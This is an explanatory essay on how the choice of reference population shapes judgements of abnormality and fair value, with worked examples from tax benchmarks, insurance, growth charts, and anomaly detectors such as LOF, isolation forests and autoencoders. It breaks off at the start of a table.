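# Choosing the reference population when an AI judges what counts as normal

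## What does it mean to call something abnormal?

To call something abnormal is to claim that it differs too much from what similar cases lead us to expect. Tax officers make this claim about returns, hospital laboratories about blood samples, and insurers about drivers' accident records. Software now makes many of these comparisons, and some of it uses machine learning to derive the norm from past cases instead of following a written rule. The result depends as much on the other cases, and on someone's decision about which ones to use, as on the case being judged, though it looks like a fact about that case alone.

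A judgement that something is abnormal has three parts. The reference population is the set of cases whose values define what is normal, such as last year's tax returns from shoe shops or blood samples from healthy adults. The measured quantity is what the judge compares, such as the share of a shop's sales revenue spent on stock. The cut-off is how far from normal a case must be to count as abnormal. Changing any one of these can make an ordinary case abnormal, even if the case itself stays the same.

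In everyday speech, people usually call something abnormal without naming the reference population. "Her potassium is high" implies a number and a threshold but leaves open whose potassium set the threshold. Machine learning makes this omission easy to repeat. *From Big Data to Fast Data* (2026) points out that in anomaly detection, which looks for unusual cases, the training data define "normal" implicitly. The definition then stays fixed until somebody gathers new data and retrains the model. *Unified Taxonomy for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection using Deep Learning* (2026), a survey of methods for data recorded over time, reports that a specialist has often first gone through the old records and labelled some of them normal. Either way, people have settled the reference population before the first new case arrives.

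### Measuring the distance

Suppose five shoe shops spend 49, 53, 55, 57 and 61 cents of each dollar of sales on the shoes they sell. The mean, the sum divided by the number of shops, is 55. The standard deviation measures how widely the shops scatter around that mean. It is the square root of the average squared gap from the mean. Here the gaps are −6, −2, 0, 2 and 6, the average of their squares is 16, and the standard deviation is 4.

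A z-score states one case's distance from the mean in standard deviations:

z = (value − mean) / standard deviation

A new shop at 59 cents has a z-score of +1, and a shop at 40 cents has a z-score of −3.75. The z-score is the simplest kind of anomaly score, a number that measures how far a case lies from what the reference population would lead us to expect. It depends on the group's spread as well as its mean. If the five shops' prices had the same mean but twice the standard deviation, the 40-cent shop would score about −1.9, and a judge who flags only cases more than two standard deviations from the mean would not flag it.

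A percentile range can be found without calculating the mean. If 200 people are ranked by the result of a blood test and the lowest five and highest five are set aside, the remaining 190 span the central 95 per cent, from the 2.5th percentile (the value below which 2.5 per cent of people fall) to the 97.5th. If the results follow a bell-shaped curve, known as the normal distribution, this range ends about two standard deviations either side of the mean. If the data are lopsided, the two methods give different ranges. Medical laboratories commonly use the central 95 per cent, which leaves one healthy person in twenty outside the range. Timbrell (2024), in *The Role and Limitations of the Reference Interval Within Clinical Chemistry*, reports the criticism that no theory justifies choosing 95 per cent over other figures.

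Some comparisons first have to allow for differences between cases, such as size. If flats in one street sell for about $5,000 a square metre, a model that multiplies this price by floor area predicts $300,000 for a 60-square-metre flat there. This prediction from similar cases is the expected value. If the flat sells for $270,000, the residual, which is the observed value minus the expected value, is −$30,000. A more elaborate model might also use the flat's age and floor level, but its predictions would still be based on sales of other flats.

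### One shoe shop, three ranges

The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) publishes benchmarks for small businesses in about 100 industries, and its officers use them partly to look for firms that may be hiding income. The ATO's *What it means to be outside the benchmark range*, updated in March 2026, gives the example of Belinda, who runs a designer footwear shop. The shop's turnover, its total sales for the year, is A$230,000. Its cost of sales, what it paid for the stock it sold, is A$92,000. That is 40 per cent of turnover, well below the benchmark range of 51 to 59 per cent for footwear retailers of that size.

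The measure is simply cost of sales divided by turnover, but choosing the reference population took more work. The ATO's *Benchmarking methodology* describes how staff start from the industry code on tax returns and keywords in trading names, then leave out insolvent firms, firms that reported several activities and firms that had traded for less than a year when the tax year began. They also remove outliers using the Mahalanobis distance, which takes all of a firm's ratios into account at once, and split the remaining firms into bands by turnover. The population that defines an ordinary shoe shop therefore excludes the most unusual ones.

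The published range covers only about 30 per cent of the businesses in a band, those around the mean. Heath (2025), in *Cumpston Sarjeant review steps 7 to 12*, checked the arithmetic for the tax office, found it correct, and called the 30 per cent figure "a policy decision". Among beauty businesses with turnover above $400,000, 130 out of 355 had total expenses above the top of the published range, which was 92 per cent of turnover. A cut-off meant to catch only the highest 5 per cent would have been 99 per cent of turnover.

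We can now compare Belinda's shop with the footwear ranges for all three turnover bands. For each band, the expected cost of sales is the band's average ratio times the shop's $230,000 turnover, and the residual is the shop's actual cost of sales, $92,000, minus that figure.

| Turnover band | Average ratio | Range | Expected cost of sales | Residual | Shop at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $65,000–$180,000 | 49% | 40–59% | $112,700 | −$20,700 | Inside, at the edge |
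| $180,001–$600,000 | 55% | 51–59% | $126,500 | −$34,500 | Below |
| More than $600,000 | 52% | 48–56% | $119,600 | −$27,600 | Below |

In the smallest band the same ratio would be within the range. The owner, the shoes and the books are the same in every row, so the shop is no less honest in one than in another. The boundary between bands is also abrupt, so a shop at 45 per cent is inside the range with sales of $180,000 but below it with sales of $180,001. The reference population also depends on the year of the data. In the March 2025 version of the ATO's *What it means to be outside the benchmark range*, the ranges for the two smaller bands were 44 to 59 and 48 to 59 per cent, so Belinda's 40 per cent would have fallen below both.

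In the ATO's account, Belinda checks the records and finds them correct. The shop buys its stock cheaply and sells it at a higher mark-up than its competitors. Its result is therefore a false flag, a case marked abnormal although nothing is wrong with it. The ATO warns owners in *Compare your small business performance with industry benchmarks* that being outside a range does not always mean something is wrong.

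The opposite error is a missed case, in which something is wrong but the case looks ordinary against the norm. Suppose instead that Belinda had left $50,000 of cash sales off the return. Declared turnover would be $180,000 and the ratio 51 per cent, close to the average for the smallest band, so the dishonest return would look more ordinary than the honest one. Hiding sales pushes this ratio up, so a low ratio is evidence against hidden sales. Heath likewise argues that firms with low total-expense ratios are declaring high profits compared with their peers and are less likely to have broken the rules. An auditor who treated both ends of the range alike would lose that information.

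Belinda might object that a designer shoe shop should be compared with other designer shoe shops. That would be a more local baseline, meaning a norm computed only from the case's own small group. A pooled baseline is computed from all groups together, and the ATO's bands lie somewhere in between. Narrowing the group makes its average less stable, and the ATO requires at least 50 businesses in a band before it publishes the kind of benchmark it uses to look for unreported income.

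### Common, healthy, fair

A reference population that fits the case more closely is also not always what the judge needs, because "normal" has several meanings. It can mean common, or typical of most cases. It can mean healthy or lawful, as when a heart pumps as it should or a tax return includes what the law requires. It can also mean fair, as when someone calls a price or an insurance premium normal and means that nobody has cause to complain about it. A range computed from data is direct evidence only of what is common.

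The meanings of "normal" have long been confused. The word took on its modern sense in the 1820s, mainly in medicine, where it meant the opposite of "pathological". The statistical sense spread later. Kabbach (2025), in *Normality and the Turing Test*, traces part of the confusion to Adolphe Quetelet, a Belgian astronomer who turned to statistics. Astronomers averaged repeated measurements of a star to cancel their errors. Quetelet averaged measurements of people in the same way and treated the resulting "Average Man" as an ideal from which real people deviate. Kabbach contrasts this with King's 1945 remark that "the average may be, and very often is, abnormal."

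An average can be a poor standard when most people break the rules. If most cafés in a city left some cash sales off their tax returns, a benchmark built from those returns would accurately describe common practice, but a café that declared everything would stand out for its low ratio of costs to sales. Removing outliers would not help, since it would remove the honest café.

Doctors who measure children distinguish the common from the healthy more carefully than most. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes charts of how American children grew between 1963 and 1994. For children under two, it recommends charts from the World Health Organization (WHO) instead, which show how healthy, well-fed children should grow, as the CDC's *Comparing Growth Chart Methodologies* explains. Because the children in the WHO charts are expected to be healthy, the CDC's *Assessing Growth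 Using the WHO Growth Charts* advises more extreme cut-offs than for the American charts. *Challenges in Use of Adolescent Anthropometry for Understanding the Burden of Malnutrition* notes that unhealthy children left in a reference population can stretch or skew its range. A stretched range lets more sick children pass as normal.

A growth curve drawn from one community's own children will usually match them better than a global curve, as *Use of WHO Growth Standards Rather Than Locally Specific Linear Growth Curves* (2025) grants. But it only shows how those children grow, so if many of them are underfed, it will show underfed growth as normal. Whether Belinda's shop should be judged against a designer-shoe baseline likewise depends on what the baseline is for. That baseline is probably best for predicting the shop's costs, but it won't show whether the whole trade under-reports.

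Ordinary speakers blend the average and the ideal when they call something normal, without noticing. Bear and Knobe, in *Normality* (2016), asked 92 people online about 20 topics. One group guessed the average amount, another gave the ideal amount and a third gave the normal amount. For daily hours of television, the average was put at 4.00, the ideal at 2.34 and the normal at 3.03. The normal amount fell between the average and the ideal for 70 per cent of the topics. Cheating on taxes was an exception, with the normal amount (about $637) above both the average ($605) and the ideal ($136). The exact figures deserve little weight, because roughly 30 people answered each question and the topics were picked because their average and ideal seemed likely to differ. But the paper's later experiments, including one about an invented hunting tool, showed the same mixture. Someone who reads that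 their tax return is "abnormal" may well take it as an accusation, even if the software measured only its distance from a mean.

A similar pull appears in language models, which are programs trained to predict text. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) found that further training on human approval made these models worse at predicting people's actual choices in bargaining and other multi-round games.

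Laboratories now print "reference interval" instead of "normal range", partly because, as Timbrell explains, patients could take a result outside the "normal" range as a sign of illness. The new name does not prevent all confusion. Ferritin, for example, is a protein that indicates how much iron the body has stored, and some reports give the level at which those stores are empty as the bottom of the healthy range. *Clinical Reasoning as the Guiding Framework in Medical Biochemical Test Reporting* (2026) warns that a doctor who waits for that level may react too late, for instance when a cancer is causing slow bleeding.

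### Flagging and valuing

"Normal" comes to mean "fair" when the comparison determines how much someone must pay. According to the ATO's *Types of small business benchmarks*, the ATO may use the same range both to compare businesses and to work out how much tax a business should have paid when its records are missing. Suppose a shoe shop can prove it sold stock costing $92,000 but has no record of its sales. If an auditor assumes that the stock cost 55 per cent of turnover, the average for the middle band, the shop's turnover comes to about $167,000. Using the smallest band's average of 49 per cent gives about $188,000. The difference of about $20,000 in taxable sales comes entirely from the choice of reference population. The estimates can't be used to choose the right band, because the middle band's average gives a turnover that falls in the smallest band, and the smallest band's average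 gives one that falls in the middle band.

A fair value is the price, premium or assessment that comparison with other cases implies. An insurer computes one when it sets a premium from the claims of similar drivers, and an assessor does the same when valuing a house from recent sales nearby. Flagging a case as abnormal uses the same comparison between the case and what its reference population implies. The judge then keeps the observed value and reports that it lies too far from the implied one, whereas in valuing the judge replaces the observed value with the implied one.

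## Is there one correct reference population for each person?

Belinda's shop is a footwear retailer, a designer retailer, a small business and a tenant on a particular street, and an auditor could compare it with others in any of these groups. Every case belongs to many groups, and its probability or norm depends on the group chosen. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, where "reference class" means the same as "reference population".

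In *The Logic of Chance*, the English logician John Venn treated a probability as a proportion in a long series of cases, as when eight in ten men aged fifty live eleven years more. In a passage from the 1876 edition, reprinted in *John Venn on the Reference Class Problem* (2014), he started instead from an individual, John Smith, who is a man, a consumptive (he has tuberculosis) and a native of a northern climate. Some classes sit inside others, as men do inside animals, but consumptives and northerners only overlap. Smith belongs equally to all his classes, so examining him more closely won't show which one to use. Venn concluded that there are "no logical grounds of decision" and that something other than Smith has to settle the choice.

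In an invented example, an insurer covers Rosa, who drives a taxi in a country district. Last year, 20 per cent of its taxi drivers made a claim (2,000 of 10,000), as did 6 per cent of its customers in her district (480 of 8,000). Both rates are correct and Rosa is in both groups, but if the average claim costs $5,000, covering her costs $1,000 a year at the taxi drivers' rate and $300 at the district's.

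The insurer also can't work out a compromise from the two rates. Suppose 40 customers drive taxis in the district. All or none of them could have made claims last year without changing the totals for the two larger groups.

### The narrowest class

The best-known rule for choosing a reference population is to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist, as the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach recommended in 1949. Buchholz (2023), in *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem*, cites formal arguments by Thorn and by Wallmann that the narrowest class gives the most accurate predictions. For example, a doctor who learns that a patient smokes should use the disease rate for smokers instead of the rate for everybody.

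Rosa's insurer can't use the rule to choose, though, because taxi drivers and district residents overlap but neither group contains the other, so neither is narrower. The district group is smaller, at 8,000 people against 10,000, but that is no reason to think it a better guide to Rosa's driving. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, adds that it would also be a mistake to call two such classes equally narrow just because each takes one extra description to define. For this situation, Reichenbach advised collecting more data on the people who are in both groups.

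The overlap is also the group with the least data. Suppose five of the 40 local taxi drivers claimed, or 12.5 per cent. Two claims more or fewer would have made it 17.5 or 7.5 per cent, so the figure depends heavily on chance. If we also match on Rosa's age, car and shifts, she is soon the only person in her class. Reichenbach required statistics to be "reliable" to stop the narrowing before then, but didn't say how much data makes a statistic reliable. Hájek doubts that any sample size could define reliability. Buchholz replies that, where the aim is prediction, information is reliable to the extent that it leads to accurate predictions. That test is much more useful to an insurer with thousands of predictions to check than to one with 40.

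Wesley Salmon, an American philosopher, proposed stopping instead at the broadest class that no further relevant fact would divide. If taxi drivers with red cars file claims as often as other taxi drivers, the insurer should ignore the colour and keep the larger group. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, point out that Salmon's condition covers every possible way of dividing the class, and no finite set of records can establish that none of them matters.

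Which facts are relevant also depends on what the judge already knows. Roth and Tolbert retell a story from the historian John Hope Franklin, who was Black. As he walked through his Washington club, a white woman handed him her coat check and ordered him to fetch her coat. Most of the club's attendants were Black and few of its members were, so his race was some evidence that he was an attendant. But every attendant wore a uniform, and a glance at Franklin's clothes would have shown that he wasn't one.

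Philosophers often use L. Jonathan Cohen's example of a rodeo where most of the crowd has not paid. In Renée Bolinger's version, which Roth and Tolbert quote, 10 of the 1,000 people present paid. The crowd includes 10 former boy scouts, 9 of whom paid, and 3 Canadians, 2 of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian scout. The chance that he sneaked in is 99 per cent if we count him as a spectator, 10 per cent as a scout and 33 per cent as a Canadian.

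The example is flawed because its totals show that Alfred paid. Nine scouts and two Canadians make eleven payers, but only ten people paid, so one payer must be both a scout and a Canadian, and that can only be Alfred. This deduction is possible because the groups are so small, and Rosa's insurer can't make a similar one about her.

### A different meaning of probability

If a probability is a proportion in a group, it changes with the group. Hájek argues that every informative account of probability has this problem, including those that don't define probability as a proportion.

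Some philosophers say that a probability is the tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome, but it is unclear whether the set-up in Rosa's case is a year of taxi driving or a year of taxi driving on quiet roads. Others take probability to be the degree to which evidence supports a conclusion, which varies with the evidence used. Probability might also be a person's degree of belief. If any consistent set of beliefs will do, nobody has to choose a reference class, but the theory also gives the insurer no reason to prefer 6 per cent to 90. If beliefs must follow observed rates, somebody has to choose which rates. Hájek calls the accounts that avoid this choice "no-theory theories", because they leave it unclear why anyone should act on a probability at all.

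Hájek's partial solution is to treat every probability as conditional. Rosa's chance of a claim is 20 per cent *given that she is a taxi driver* and 6 per cent *given that she lives in the district*, and the two statements do not conflict. This removes the puzzle about which one is her real probability but, as Hájek concedes, does not settle which one the insurer should use to set her premium.

### Letting the data pick the class

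Courts have to pick a number anyway. Cheng (2009), a law professor, lists toxic torts, property valuation and drug smuggling among the cases where the problem comes up. In the smuggling case, *United States v. Shonubi*, officers at New York's Kennedy Airport caught Charles Shonubi, a Nigerian citizen, with 427.7 grams of heroin in December 1991. He had made at least seven earlier trips, and under the sentencing rules his sentence depended on the total amount he had smuggled across all eight.

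As Buchholz recounts, the court first multiplied 427.7 grams by eight to get about 3.4 kilograms, in effect using a reference class containing only Shonubi. That sentence was overturned for lack of "specific evidence". The next estimate used the amounts carried by 117 other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport between Shonubi's first and last trips. Cheng asked why the class should be those 117 rather than all smugglers at Kennedy, Nigerian smugglers at any airport, or smugglers in general. Shonubi also worked as a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, and using toll collectors as the class would have given a much lower estimate.

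Cheng's answer, in *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem*, is to treat the choice of class as a choice between statistical models. Each fact that defines a class, such as nationality or airport, becomes a variable in a formula that predicts the amount carried. The best class is then the one whose formula does best on a standard measure, such as the Akaike information criterion:

AIC = 2p − 2 ln L

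Here p is the number of quantities the model has to estimate from the data, and L is the probability that the fitted model gives to the observed data. A lower score is better, and each extra quantity adds two points, so adding nationality improves the score only if it raises ln L by more than one. Both sides in a trial can run this comparison, which is better than arguing about whom Shonubi resembles. But it can only rank classes that somebody has thought of and has data for. Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, replied to Cheng with a related method that starts with as many variables as the data allow and discounts or drops the irrelevant ones.

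Buchholz thinks both methods fail when there are many relevant facts and comparatively few cases. A model that uses all the facts will fit the quirks of its sample and predict new cases badly, while a model simple enough to avoid that has to leave relevant facts out.

In Buchholz's view, deep neural networks, layered models with many adjustable weights, can escape this squeeze in some settings. A photograph supplies thousands of pixel values, so a network that uses them all uses an extremely narrow class, and a large collection of photographs makes the statistics reliable. Such a model can still do well on new cases, although textbooks would predict that it memorises its examples and does badly. Belkin and colleagues found in 2019 that as models grow, their error on new cases falls, rises until they can fit every training example exactly, and then falls again, typically below its earlier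 minimum. One explanation is that the usual training method tends to settle on small weights, so that unhelpful pixels count for little. The network would then be using all the relevant facts and no others, which is close to what Salmon asked for.

Buchholz claims this only for some cases of prediction. Training can stop at a poor solution, and slight changes to an image can fool some networks. The choice of example also matters, because the pixels of a cat photograph nearly determine whether it shows a cat, while nothing in Rosa's file determines whether she will have an accident next year.

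Roth and Tolbert reject the claim. In their view, training a network amounts to grouping similar cases automatically, so the model still contains a choice of group. They point out that equally accurate networks often give the same person different predictions, which is known as predictive multiplicity. If training found the one right class for each person, the networks should agree. Suppose a hospital sends nurses to the homes of the patients most likely to be readmitted within 12 weeks. Two equally accurate models may rank the same patient near the top of one list and far down the other, and the hospital can't cite accuracy as its reason for using one over the other.

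### What an 8 means for Emily

Perhaps a score doesn't have to come from the one correct reference class, as long as it is right on average. Scores are calibrated if the outcome happens as often as they imply, so that eight in ten people scored 8 out of 10 go on to have it. Many writers on fairness also want scores to be calibrated within named groups, such as each race, so that an 8 "means the same thing" whoever receives it.

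Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that it can't do this for an individual. Hu imagines people of two races, two ages and two sexes, with equal numbers in all eight combinations and a score of 8 for everyone. The scores are calibrated by race and by age. They are not calibrated by sex, since 92.5 per cent of the men have the outcome and 67.5 per cent of the women. Emily is white, female and 20 years old. Hu's figures give these rates for the groups she belongs to:

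| Group | Share with the outcome |
|---|---|
| White | 80% |
| Aged 20 | 80% |
| White, aged 20 | 80% |
| Female | 67.5% |
| White, female | 65% |
| Female, aged 20 | 65% |
| White, female, aged 20 | 70% |

Someone who thinks of Emily as white reads her 8 as 80 per cent, and someone who thinks of her as a woman reads it as 67.5. Narrowing the group doesn't settle the rate either. It is 80 per cent for white people, 65 for white women and 70 for white women her age, and one more fact might change it again.

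Checking more groups cannot close the gap completely. The people who scored 8 and did not have the outcome are also a group, and the rate among them is zero, so only a predictor that never errs could be calibrated in every group. Researchers can calibrate a model within many overlapping groups at once, which they call multicalibration, and Hu grants that this may make its predictions more accurate. But some groups will always be left out, and Emily's right group may be one of them. Hu adds that anyone who knew the right group for each person could look up its rate and would not need the guarantee.

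Calibration is still useful to an insurer, because scores that are right on average let it collect roughly enough to pay its claims. Defenders of calibration can also say that, as groups, white people and Black people who score 8 have the outcome equally often on average. Hu calls this "cold comfort" to the individuals scored, and it doesn't tell Emily what her own score means.

### Settling a disagreement between two models

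Roth and Tolbert accept that one person's probability stays undetermined. Whether or not Rosa makes a claim this year, the outcome refutes neither 20 per cent nor 6 per cent. But they argue that an institution scoring thousands of people is better placed, because it can test two models against each other on the people to whom the models assign different probabilities. The method comes from a 2023 paper by Roth, Tolbert and Scott Weinstein.

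Suppose Rosa's insurer has two models of equal overall accuracy, one relying mainly on trade and the other on place. The trade model scores Rosa at 20 per cent and the place model at 6 per cent. The insurer decides that gaps of up to five percentage points don't matter and lists the 9,000 customers with larger gaps. The trade model gives the higher score for 6,000 of them, including Rosa, and the place model does for the other 3,000.

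Over the 6,000, the trade model's scores average 19 per cent and the place model's average 8. The two averages can't both be right, and this time the insurer can check them by counting claims. If 540 of the 6,000 made a claim, the rate was 9 per cent and the trade model was ten points too high, so the insurer takes ten points off its scores for this group. Rosa's score falls from 20 to 10, which is within five points of the place model's 6. The insurer then lists the remaining disagreements and repeats the process.

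The same reasoning works in general. Call the tolerance ε, and suppose the models differ by more than ε on at least a share ε of all people. One of the two directions must then hold at least ε/2 of the population. In that group the models' averages are more than ε apart, so wherever the true rate lies, at least one model misses it by more than ε/2. Correcting that model lowers its squared error, the average of (score − outcome)², by at least the group's share of the population times the square of the miss:

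(ε/2) × (ε/2)² = ε³/8

Squared error can't fall below zero, so the corrections must end. When they do, the models differ by more than ε on at most a fraction ε of people, and neither is less accurate than at the start.

The arithmetic also shows how models can be equally accurate while disagreeing about thousands of people. Taking ten points off the 6,000 customers' scores lowers the trade model's mean squared error by 0.06 × 0.10², or 0.0006. If one customer in ten makes a claim, a model that gave everybody 10 per cent would have a mean squared error of 0.09. The trade model's mistake adds less than one per cent of that to its error, and the place model's mistakes on the other 3,000 can easily add as much.

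For two models with a squared error of at most 0.1, Roth and Tolbert estimate that it takes on the order of 800 rounds and 34,000 cases to bring them within five points of each other on 95 per cent of cases, with 95 per cent confidence. The number of cases needed does not grow with the number of facts in each file, but it grows fast as the tolerance shrinks. By the same formula, agreement within one point on 99 per cent of cases would take about 9.5 million cases.

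### If Rosa contests her score

Suppose Rosa complains about her premium. Given this result, she could reasonably ask whether another equally accurate model would score her very differently. If so, and if thousands of customers are in the same position, the insurer can no longer defend her score by saying that its model is accurate, because it could have tested the disagreement and corrected at least one of the models. As Roth and Tolbert note, ordinary training does not include this step, so somebody has to decide to take it.

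Her score is still not specific to her. It fell from 20 to 10 because of how 6,000 people's claims turned out, and at most 40 of those people drive taxis in her district. Those 40 had a claim rate of 12.5 per cent, which is higher than either model now gives her. They make up only 0.04 per cent of the insurer's customers, and the procedure allows the models to keep disagreeing about 5 per cent, or 5,000 people, so it could finish with the models still disagreeing about all 40 local taxi drivers.

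A five-point margin is also wide for a rare event. Scores of 6 and 11 per cent count as agreement, but at $5,000 a claim the expected costs are $300 and $550. Two models can also agree because they lack the same information. If neither has a record that Rosa drives only in daylight, both may give her the same wrong score.

Every round also relies on cases drawn from the same population as the people the models will score. If most of the insurer's records come from cities, the corrections will mainly fit city driving, and the models may end up agreeing about Rosa based on accidents in traffic she never drives in. Her objection would then be to the records, and comparing the two models won't answer it.

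## How do anomaly detectors and valuation models learn what is normal?

To object to her insurer's records, Rosa would need to find out which ones its models learned from. Belinda can easily find out her reference group, because the ATO publishes its industry codes and turnover bands. Most anomaly detectors come with no such list. An engineer supplies a file of past cases and a few settings, and the software calculates a norm from them. The reference population depends on the file, the settings and the method of calculation.

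In an invented example, a file lists the cost of sales of 14 small firms as a percentage of turnover. Eight clothing shops are spread out at 25, 30, 35 and so on up to 60. Five petrol stations, which earn thin margins on fuel, are close together at 86, 87, 88, 89 and 90, and a sixth is at 94. Hidden sales raise this ratio, so an auditor would want to look at the sixth station, but the file does not record which firm belongs to which trade.

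### Global and local distance

The simplest detector computes a z-score from the whole file. The mean is 62.4 and the standard deviation 24.6, so the station at 94 scores +1.3 and passes a cut-off of two standard deviations. The clothing shop at 25 is further from the mean, at −1.5. The station at 94 would score +4.2 against the five ordinary stations alone, whose mean is 88 and standard deviation 1.4.

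Another detector measures each firm's average distance from its three nearest neighbours. The station at 94 has neighbours at 90, 89 and 88, an average gap of 5 points. For the clothing shops the average gap is between 6.7 and 10, so any cut-off low enough to flag the station also flags all eight shops. The detector compares each firm with its own neighbours but applies the same cut-off to all of them. *LOF* (Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, 2000) shows the same problem with 400 loosely spread points, 100 tightly packed ones and a stray point just outside the tight cluster. No single distance cut-off catches the stray point without also catching points in the loose cluster.

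Their remedy, the local outlier factor (LOF), compares how crowded a case's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' surroundings are. The user picks a number of neighbours, k. For a case p and a neighbour o:

reach(p, o) = the larger of (distance from p to o) and (distance from o to its own k-th nearest neighbour)

density(p) = 1 / (average reach from p to its k nearest neighbours)

LOF(p) = (average density of p's neighbours) / density(p)

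Taking the larger distance in the first line keeps tiny chance gaps from producing enormous densities. A LOF near 1 means a case is about as crowded as its neighbours, and a higher LOF means it sits in emptier space than they do.

With k = 3, the station at 94 has reach values of 4, 5 and 6, which average 5, so its density is 1/5, or 0.20. Its three neighbours have densities of 0.43, 0.43 and 0.40, which average 0.42, so its LOF is 0.42/0.20, or 2.1. The clothing shops all score close to 1, because each is about as widely spaced as its neighbours. LOF therefore flags the station, which passed both global tests. For comparison, when Breunig and colleagues scored National Hockey League players from 1996 on points and penalties, the most unusual player had a LOF of 2.4.

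### Changing the number of neighbours

With the same data and k set to 5, the odd station's LOF falls to 0.94, and it passes. Each ordinary station has only four other ordinary stations near it, so its fifth neighbour must be the firm at 94. The long distance to that firm lowers every ordinary station's density, and the odd station no longer looks more isolated than the rest. In a tight cluster of 40 stations, the same thing would happen at k = 40.

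Breunig and colleagues describe a larger version, with groups of 10, 35 and 500 points. The 10 points are strong outliers when k is between 10 and 35. From k = 36, the neighbourhoods of the 35 points begin to include some of the 10, and the two groups start to get similar scores. From k = 45, the 35 points are outliers too, because their neighbourhoods reach into the group of 500. Breunig and colleagues leave it to the user to decide whether 35 similar cases are a group or a set of outliers.

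The software setting k, a whole number, determines the reference population by fixing how many neighbors the detector compares each firm with. If k is smaller than the number of firms in a trade, the detector judges each firm against its own trade, while a larger k brings in firms from other trades. *A New Local Distance-Based Outlier Detection Approach for Scattered Real-World Data* (2009) warns that setting k too high in a related method turns a local test back into a global one.

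Breunig and colleagues suggest computing the LOF for a range of neighbourhood sizes k, starting at 10 to 20 for most data, and ranking each case by its highest score. They use the highest score to catch each case at the size where it stands out most. The detector therefore judges a firm against whichever neighbourhood makes it look most anomalous.

### Isolation forests

Liu, Ting and Zhou (2012), in *Isolation-based anomaly detection*, use an isolation forest, which finds anomalies without measuring distances or densities. Because anomalies are "few and different", random cuts should separate them from the other cases quickly. The software picks a random feature, cuts the data at a random value of it, and repeats this within each part until every case is alone. In an illustration from lecture slides by Hiji, of the University of Bucharest, an ordinary point takes 12 cuts to isolate and an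 anomaly takes 4. The software repeats the whole process to build many trees, and the cases that take the fewest cuts on average get the highest anomaly scores.

In the file of 14 firms, the first cut falls at random between 25 and 94. It has a 4 in 69 chance of landing in the 4-point gap below the station at 94, which would isolate the station, and a 5 in 69 chance of isolating the clothing shop at 25. Averaged over all possible trees, both firms take about 3.1 cuts to isolate, so the forest gives the suspicious station about the same score as an honest shop at the edge of a trade where figures vary widely.

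| Test | Station at 94 | Station at 88 | Clothing shop at 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| z-score, all 14 firms | +1.3 | +1.0 | −1.5 |
| Average gap to 3 nearest firms | 5.0 | 1.3 | 10.0 |
| LOF, k = 3 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| LOF, k = 5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average cuts to isolate | 3.1 | 5.4 | 3.1 |

A forest trained only on the six stations would isolate the odd one after 1.6 cuts on average and the others after 2.6 to 3.7. So the reference population is the sample used to train each tree. The version sold by MathWorks, the maker of MATLAB, draws at most 256 training cases for each tree. If one firm in a thousand is a petrol station, more than three-quarters of the trees will have no petrol station in their sample.

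### Autoencoders and residuals

An autoencoder is a neural network trained to compress each record into a few numbers and then rebuild the original record from them. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error, usually the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt entries. The network's weights don't store the training cases as separate records, so nobody can look up which of them a new case is being compared with.

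Suppose every firm in the training data spends twice as much on wages as on rent. The simplest kind of autoencoder will learn to rebuild both figures from a single number. When a firm reports $10,000 in rent and $40,000 in wages, the network rebuilds them as $18,000 and $36,000, the nearest pair that follows the pattern. In thousands, the errors are 8 and 4, and the score is the mean of their squares, (64 + 16) / 2 = 40. The firm may simply belong to a trade that needs more staff and less space.

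A firm with $10 million in rent and $20 million in wages gets an anomaly score of zero, even if every training firm was less than a hundredth of its size. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves that a case can score zero however far it lies from the training data, as long as it follows the learned pattern. Bouman and Heskes found similar failures in more complex networks. They trained one on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s, then generated an image that resembled none of these digits. The network rebuilt that image with an error of 0.014, while its lowest error on a real training digit was 8.47. In a network trained on 0s and 1s, a blend of the two digits also passed as normal. The failures did not appear with every choice of digits or every random starting point, but without known anomalies to test on, a user can't tell a sound network from a faulty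 one.

Other detectors predict each entry on a record from the remaining entries and score the residual, usually divided by the typical size of the residuals. The US Internal Revenue Service has models that look for unusual amounts on single lines of a return. In this method, the reference population depends on which facts go into the prediction. *Anomaly Detection* (Chandola et al., 2009) separates the facts that place a case in a context from the facts under judgement. In its example, a person who normally spends $100 a week on shopping spends $1,000 in Christmas week every year. Spending $1,000 in a July week would be an anomaly, but only a model that includes the date can distinguish the two cases.

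For the 14 firms, a model that omits trade predicts a ratio of 62.4 for every firm. The ordinary station at 88 then has a residual of +25.6 and the odd one has +31.6, so they look similar. A model that includes trade predicts 89 for the stations, the average of the six, and the residuals become −1 and +5. Leaving trade out of the formula adds clothing shops to the stations' reference population.

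Residual scoring also misses records in which every entry is off by the same proportion, and choosing better columns does not fix this. If a café underreports its sales, purchases, wages and rent by a fifth each, the ratios between them stay the same, so every residual is ordinary.

### How a valuation model picks its comparisons

In valuation, the prediction itself becomes the price or assessment. A regression model multiplies each feature by a fitted number and adds up the results. Suppose flats of 40, 60 and 80 square metres sold for $200,000, $310,000 and $390,000. The best-fitting line rises by $4,750 per square metre and gives $490,000 for a flat of 100 square metres.

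The estimate is also a weighted sum of the three sale prices, with weights of −0.67, 0.33 and 1.33. The reference population is therefore every sale in the file. A higher price for a sale with a negative weight lowers the estimate, which an owner would probably not expect. If the smallest flat had sold for $30,000 more, the line would be flatter and the estimate for the large flat would be $20,000 lower.

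A decision tree puts each sale through a series of rules, such as whether the living area is at most 1,224.5 square feet, until the sale lands in an end group called a leaf. The tree's estimate for a new house is the average price in the leaf where that house lands. A random forest grows many trees on different random parts of the data and averages their estimates. In the example below, a forest of three trees values one house. Each entry is the share of a tree's estimate that comes from one sale, and a zero means the sale landed in a different leaf from the house.

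| Sale | Price | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Weight in forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
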